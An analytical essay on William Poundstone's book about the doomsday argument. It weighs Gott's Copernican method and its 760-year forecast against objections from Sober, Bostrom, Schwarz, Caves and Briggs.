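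Sober also proposes a test of whether people who find themselves in a species earlier tend to belong to species that die out earlier, as they should if Leslie is right. We can't test this with species, but we can with organisations. Sober joined the American Numismatic Association as a child and the American Philosophical Association as an adult. If both were equally old and still existed, Leslie's reasoning would imply that the coin collectors' association would probably disappear first. Sober sees no such tendency in organisations, or in the cities we visit or the magazines we read. He would expect one only if joining an organisation set off something like a time bomb.

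The first of these objections doesn't affect Bostrom's version of the assumption, which, he jokes, doesn't require a "time-travelling stochastic stork". The test is also less damaging than it looks, because it depends on when one person joined different organisations, whereas birth rank is more like a membership number. In any organisation that eventually closes, nine-tenths of the members will have joined after the first tenth, whatever caused it to close. No evidence could show otherwise, but evidence can give a particular member reason to think she joined early, for instance if the organisation is growing quickly and has plenty of money.

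Sober's objection to Gott is stronger. Gott's version assumes that we are observing a thing at a random moment in its lifetime, so there is a 95% chance that it will last for another 1/39 to 39 times its present age. In 1969, Gott applied this to the Soviet Union, which was then about 50 years old. By his reasoning, one in forty repressive regimes of that age should last at least another 1,950 years, which Sober thinks is far too many. The Soviet Union did collapse within Gott's limits, but they were so wide that Sober compares the test to checking whether a coin is fair by seeing if it lands heads between 1 and 99 times in 100 tosses.

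The assumption does much better for Broadway shows. Gott listed the 44 that were running in 1993, and 38 of them had closed by the start of 2002. An anonymous referee worked out for Sober how far through its run each of the 38 was when Gott made his list. Twenty were in the first half and 18 in the second, about what we'd expect from random sampling. Sober accepts that Broadway shows may fit the assumption, but says we can find this out only by looking. We can't do the same for humanity. *Experimental testing*, a forum post on the subject, points out that Gott outlived the things he made predictions about, whereas no human will be there to check a prediction about human extinction.

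### Where the debate stands

Scientific American reports that many people suspect a trick in the mathematics, but "nobody can seem to agree on where the trick lies". It lists objections about the reference class, early humans and self-indication, as well as the objection that a birth rank can't cause an asteroid impact or a nuclear war. That is true, but evidence for an event doesn't have to cause it. Raised umbrellas, for example, are evidence of rain. Sober would answer that rain causes people to raise umbrellas, while nothing similar connects our birth rank with the date of our extinction. So this objection depends on whether the argument needs a physical process behind the sampling.

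Schwarz, in *Reasoning about doom* (2024), thinks the usual presentation of the argument has more obvious faults, such as considering only two possible totals for the number of humans who will ever live. Schwarz instead considers every total from one person to 10^100 and treats them all as equally probable before taking our birth rank into account. Afterward, the probability of each total that is still possible is inversely proportional to its size, so a total of exactly 100 billion is 1,000 times as probable as one of exactly 100 trillion. But there are far more large totals than small ones, so the chance that at least half of all humans have already been born is only about 0.3%.

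Korb and Oliver had made a similar point, and Bostrom has two replies. First, the doomsday argument still lowers the expected total. In Korb and Oliver's own example, where the total can be anything up to 2,048 billion and you are the 60 billionth human, it falls from 1,054 billion to 562 billion. (Bostrom gives the first figure as 994 billion, which is the expected number of people still to be born.) Second, treating all totals as equally probable is unrealistic. He thinks the total is much more likely to be between 100 and 500 billion than in an equally wide range just above 10^20. Both replies are sound, but they confirm that with many possible totals, the prior largely determines whether the result is alarming.

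Schwarz also objects that we know much more than our birth rank. If a population of bacteria has doubled every hour for days, we expect it to keep growing for at least a while, and human population growth likewise favours a larger future population. We also know that this growth can't continue for ever, and Schwarz finds it very hard to say what all our evidence supports. A supporter of the doomsday argument can include this information in the prior, but then has to defend that prior.

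To remove these complications, Schwarz proposes a new case, Doom II. We have built a device that will kill everyone if a certain digit of a physical constant is even, and guarantee that humanity survives among the planets for millions of years if it is odd. Nobody has been able to measure that digit. There are only two possibilities here, and one half seems the right prior for each. Yet if the total number of humans who ever live is 100 billion in the first case and 100 trillion in the second, the doomsday argument implies that we should be 99.9% sure the digit is even. Leslie can't appeal to an open future, because the digit already has its value. The self-indication assumption would bring the probability back to 50%, but anyone who adopts it for this reason has to explain why the presumptuous philosopher is wrong.

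## How far Poundstone accepts that doom comes sooner

Schwarz's case, like all of Leslie's, needs a prior probability of early extinction. Poundstone instead endorses Gott's version, which doesn't need one. Gott calls it the Copernican method, after Copernicus, who argued that the Earth has no special place in the universe. Gott thinks we should not expect to have a special place in time either.

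### Gott at the Berlin Wall

In *A grim reckoning*, Gott (1997) describes how he hit on the method in 1969, when he visited the Berlin Wall during a European holiday. The Wall was then eight years old. He had no special knowledge of East–West relations, but he had come at no particular moment in the Wall's history, so he reckoned there was a 50% chance that he was seeing it during the middle half of its existence. The Wall's future would be three times as long as its past at the start of that period and a third as long at the end, so he told a friend there was a 50% chance that it would last more than another two and two-thirds years but less than 24. It came down 20 years later.

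When he published the method in *Nature*, Gott used 95% instead of 50%, as scientists usually do. This leaves out only the first and last fortieth of a thing's lifetime, which is where the limits of 1/39 and 39 come from. Brian (2007), in *Against the Copernicans*, a critical post on the blog Crooked Timber, discusses the general formula. The chance that the future will be between a and b times as long as the past is:

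1/(a + 1) − 1/(b + 1)

For the Wall, a is 1/3 and b is 3, which gives 3/4 − 1/4, or 50%. When a is 1/39 and b is 39, the formula gives 39/40 − 1/40, or 95%.

Among the New York shows that Gott used as a test, *The Will Rogers Follies* had been open for 757 days and closed after another 101. *Kiss of the Spider Woman* had been open for 24 days and ran for another 765, which is still within a factor of 39. Three mathematicians at the University of Southampton applied the formula to Britain's Conservative government, which had been in power for 14 years in 1993. They predicted that it would last another 4.3 months to 546 years, and it lost office three and a half years later. A prediction with such a wide range is unlikely to be wrong, which was Sober's complaint about the Soviet prediction.

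### From 200,000 years to 760

Gott first applied the formula to humanity's age in years. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years, so it should last at least another 5,100 years but less than 7.8 million. The formula gives even odds of extinction within the next 200,000 years.

This calculation treats us as equally likely to live in any year of human history. But far more people are alive in some periods than in others, so a random human is more likely to live in a crowded one. BroBible's *Expert Predicts The Human Race Will Become Extinct* quotes Poundstone's solution, which is to use the birth clock. In his list of all human births, half the people are in the first half, however long the list is. If we are equally likely to be in either half, there is a 50% chance that no more people will be born in the future than in the past.

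About 100 billion people have been born so far, and about 130 million are born each year. At that rate the next 100 billion births would take 769 years, which Poundstone gives as about 760. The same figures and Gott's formula give the rest of the forecast:

| Chance that humanity ends within this time | Further births | Years at the current birth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 2.6 billion | 20 |
| 10% | 11 billion | 85 |
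| 50% | 100 billion | 770 |
| 75% | 300 billion | 2,300 |
| 90% | 900 billion | 6,900 |
| 97.5% | 3.9 trillion | 30,000 |

100 billion births in 200,000 years is an average of 500,000 a year. Today's rate is 260 times as high, so the birth clock puts the halfway point 260 times sooner than Gott's calculation in years. The figure of 760 years therefore depends as much on the assumption that births will continue at today's rate as on the Copernican method.

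The range is also very wide. BroBible reports that in 1993 Gott put the limits at 12 and 18,000 years, evidently using a lower estimate of past births. RealClearBooks mentions estimates that we could be gone "in as little as 12 years", but if this is Gott's lower limit, he gives only a 1 in 40 chance of extinction that soon.

### What Poundstone says he believes

In his FAQ, Poundstone says he first thought the doomsday argument was "completely nuts". He took it for a classic paradox, in which seemingly logical steps lead to a conclusion so absurd that one of the steps must be wrong. He now believes that Gott's version contains no "error" and that, "given its modest assumptions", its predictions are "valid statements of probability".

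Poundstone is less guarded in the book. When people ask how long we have left, he writes, "My standard answer is 760 years." He is surprised by how often they are relieved that this is too far off to affect anyone they know. Given the dangers, he calls a 50 percent chance of surviving that long "pretty good".

Poundstone's view of the Carter–Leslie version is unclear. The FAQ names Carter and Leslie as supporters of the doomsday argument, but the verdict that follows covers only Gott's version. Poundstone rejects twelve common refutations, which suggests some sympathy with Carter and Leslie, since several of the usual objections would count against both versions. But someone can reject objections to the argument without accepting it, as Bostrom does. Poundstone also reports that Bostrom rejects the doomsday shift, and he does not disagree in that passage.

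### Even odds without a doomsday shift

This uncertainty matters because only the Carter–Leslie version implies that doom will probably come sooner than we thought. Leslie raised his estimate of the risk of extinction within five centuries from 5% to 40%. Poundstone's figures happen to give almost the same risk, about 39%, but Gott's formula gives this result however likely one previously thought extinction was.

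A pessimist could accept the figure of 760 years and conclude that doom will come later than they expected. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that humanity will die out within a century. Gott's formula puts the chance at about 12%, so replacing your estimate with his would make you much more hopeful. The Carter–Leslie argument would instead make you more pessimistic than you already were.

A supporter of Gott might still be relying on a doomsday shift without noticing it. Gott's odds follow from Bayes' theorem if the probability of each possible total N, given how many people have been born so far, is proportional to 1/N². P. Buch, who criticised Gott in a letter to *Nature*, got this result from a prior proportional to 1/N, which makes a total between 100 billion and 1 trillion as probable as one between 1 trillion and 10 trillion. Self-sampling supplies a likelihood of 1/N, and multiplying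 the two gives 1/N². Gott accepted this derivation, which includes a doomsday shift because of the likelihood.

The physicist Carlton Caves of the University of New Mexico thinks Buch's derivation is wrong. Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, points out that finding something in progress at a random time favours longer durations, because you are more likely to catch something that lasts a long time. Learning its age then cancels this effect exactly, so all you have learned is that it didn't finish sooner. Applied to births, this is the same cancellation as under the self-indication assumption. To get Gott's odds from it, you need a prior that is already proportional to 1/N², so that each tenfold increase in the total is ten times less probable than the last. That prior is pessimistic from the start, and there is no doomsday shift.

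So accepting the 760 years does not commit Poundstone to the shift. His FAQ explains the doomsday argument in terms of self-sampling, which fits Buch's derivation better than Caves's. But his finding no error in Gott's odds is compatible with either derivation.

### What Gott leaves out

Bostrom thinks Gott's version is incorrect. In *The Doomsday Argument* he imagines that you belong to a terrorist group that is ready to destroy Stonehenge tonight. You would be foolish to predict from its age alone how much longer Stonehenge will stand. Gott could reply that his formula applies only when we know nothing else relevant, but then he couldn't apply it to humanity, because we know a great deal about the dangers we face. Bostrom considers Leslie's version a great improvement because it includes this knowledge in the prior.

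According to Poundstone, Bostrom puts the probability of long-term survival at three in four. Gott's formula, with Poundstone's figures, gives humanity the same chance of surviving at least another 250 years or so. Unless Bostrom's "long term" is very short, he and Poundstone disagree considerably about our prospects, even though neither explicitly relies on a doomsday shift.

Caves gives examples in which the formula is plainly wrong. In one, you knock at the wrong house and learn that a woman inside is celebrating her 50th birthday. By Gott's formula, she has a 50% chance of living past 100 and a one in three chance of living past 150. In another, terrorists lock you in a room with a timer that will release poison gas after 30 minutes and has been running for 20. You know that you have exactly ten minutes left, but the formula gives you a two in three chance of surviving at least another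 ten.

Caves agrees that if you found the timer running and couldn't see how long it had been going, you would be equally likely to be in the first or second half of the 30 minutes. Once you read the timer, those odds no longer apply. Gott knew when the Berlin Wall had been built, so in Caves's view he could no longer treat his visit as random. The same objection applies to Poundstone's list. Half of all humans are in the first half of the list, but it doesn't follow that someone who knows she is about the 100 billionth has a 50% chance of being in that half.

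### The dog bet

Caves proposed a bet to test whether Gott believed his own formula. He drew up a notarised list of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department and picked out the six that were over ten years old. Gott's formula gave each of these dogs a 50% chance of living to twice its age. Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each dog, at odds of 2 to 1 in Gott's favour, that it would not live that long. If the formula was right, Gott could expect to win $3,000 across the six bets.

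Gott refused the bet. He told the science writer James Glanz that his formula applied to all 24 dogs but that Caves had chosen the six unfairly, and added, "I just don't do bets." He also told Physics World that the bet was biased against his theory. Caves later confirmed that all six dogs had died, so he would have won $6,000, and then published a second paper with the same title, *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008).

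Gott's complaint about the selection is reasonable, but in making it he concedes much of Caves's argument. Gott regularly makes predictions about individual things whose age he knows, including humanity. If knowing that a dog is old makes the formula unreliable, he has to explain why knowing how many humans have been born does not.

His explanation is that we know how long dogs live but not how long intelligent species last. In Glanz (2000), *Point, Counterpoint and the Duration of Everything*, he says the formula may be the best estimate available where "prior information is weak", and gives intelligent species as an example. He had already written in 1997 that you can predict your own lifetime better from statistics on other people's. Caves agrees that the formula is the best we can do for something with no identifiable time scale, meaning nothing about it suggests that it will last for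 days instead of centuries, but he thinks most of the things Gott makes predictions about do have one.

Gott cites the fossil record, in which mammal species last two million years on average, and says his range in years is in line with it. An estimate based on counting births doesn't fit that record, because it gives humanity only about a 1 in 2,300 chance of lasting as long as an average mammal species if births continue at today's rate. Other mammals don't have nuclear weapons, so their record may not apply to us. But deciding whether to use it relies on the kind of information Gott's formula leaves out.

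Poundstone knew of this problem. Leon says the book reports Caves's view that Gott's method works only for processes with no characteristic duration, and that most real processes have one. Poundstone may mean the phrase "given its modest assumptions" to allow for this. If so, he is claiming that 760 years is a sound estimate for someone who knows only the number of past births and the birth rate. That claim is defensible but weaker than his standard answer suggests, because everyone who asks him how long we have left knows more than that.

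### Briggs on the missing information

On 27 June 2019 the *Wall Street Journal* published an essay by Poundstone under a headline saying that humanity may have just 760 years left. William Briggs, a writer on probability, responded the same day by adding to one of his older posts. In *The Doomsday Argument Is Doomed*, Briggs also uses numbered balls, but doesn't say how many the bag might hold. If you draw number 21, you learn only that the bag held at least 21 balls. Briggs says supporters of the doomsday argument make up the missing information about the total and then treat the result as a discovery.

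He gives the example of a bag that holds between 20 and 40 balls, with every total equally probable. Drawing number 1 raises the probability of 20 balls from 4.8% to 6.8% and lowers the probability of 40 to 3.4%. (Briggs prints 4.4% and 1.5%, which are the correct figures for a bag of 20 to 60.) He accepts that smaller totals always gain in this way, but he chose the limits of 20 and 40 himself, and they affect the probabilities more than the draw does.

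Briggs also attacks the claim that whatever number you draw, there is a 95% chance that the total is less than 20 times as large. If you know that the bag holds fewer than 20 balls, the chance is 100%. If you know it holds exactly 20 and you draw number 1, the chance is zero.

Briggs is right that a birth rank yields no probabilities by itself. This is a more serious problem for Poundstone's 760 years than for Leslie, who openly starts from an estimate of the dangers. Buch had complained that Gott's prior doesn't add up to a finite total probability. Gott replied that it is a suitable "vague" prior for someone who has no idea how large the answer will be. Caves agrees that the infinite total is harmless, since the probabilities add up to 1 once we take the present age into account. That answers Buch's complaint but not Briggs's, because a vague prior is still a choice, and a different one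 would give a different number of years.

### How reviewers read him

Reviewers interpret Poundstone's position differently. BroBible reported his even odds of human extinction within 760 years as a flat prediction. lahosken, a reader on StoryGraph, counts him among those who think doomsday is coming "perhaps in 700 years or so", but adds that the book points out how silly it is to use Gott's method for a species when we have better information. Kirkus Reviews describes the book's approach as making an implausible statement and then producing evidence that it is "maybe" true.

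*The Doomsday Calculation by William Poundstone* (2023), a review on the blog Antick Musings, describes Poundstone as a "born explainer" of other people's quarrels over assumptions. The reviewer found few of the arguments convincing but did not hold this against him. This description fits most of the book, but the reviewer overlooks that Poundstone takes a side on Gott's version.

### "Never deny the odds"

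Near the end of the book, Poundstone writes that "the first rule of defying the odds is to never deny the odds." He says that a long human future is possible but that we may have to earn it, by being wiser, kinder, more careful and luckier than ever before.

Gott draws a similar lesson. He puts our chance of colonising the whole galaxy at about one in a billion, but urges us to start a self-supporting colony on Mars while we still have a space programme, so that a disaster on Earth would not make us extinct.

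This advice fits awkwardly with Gott's formula, which uses only the number of past births and, to convert the result into years, the birth rate. Greater wisdom or care would not change the odds the formula gives, though it would lower the prior probability of early doom in the Carter–Leslie argument. Poundstone's advice is easier to reconcile with that argument, although his stated verdict doesn't extend to it. The advice also makes sense if he regards 760 years as a first estimate, which we should revise as we learn more about the dangers or act on them.
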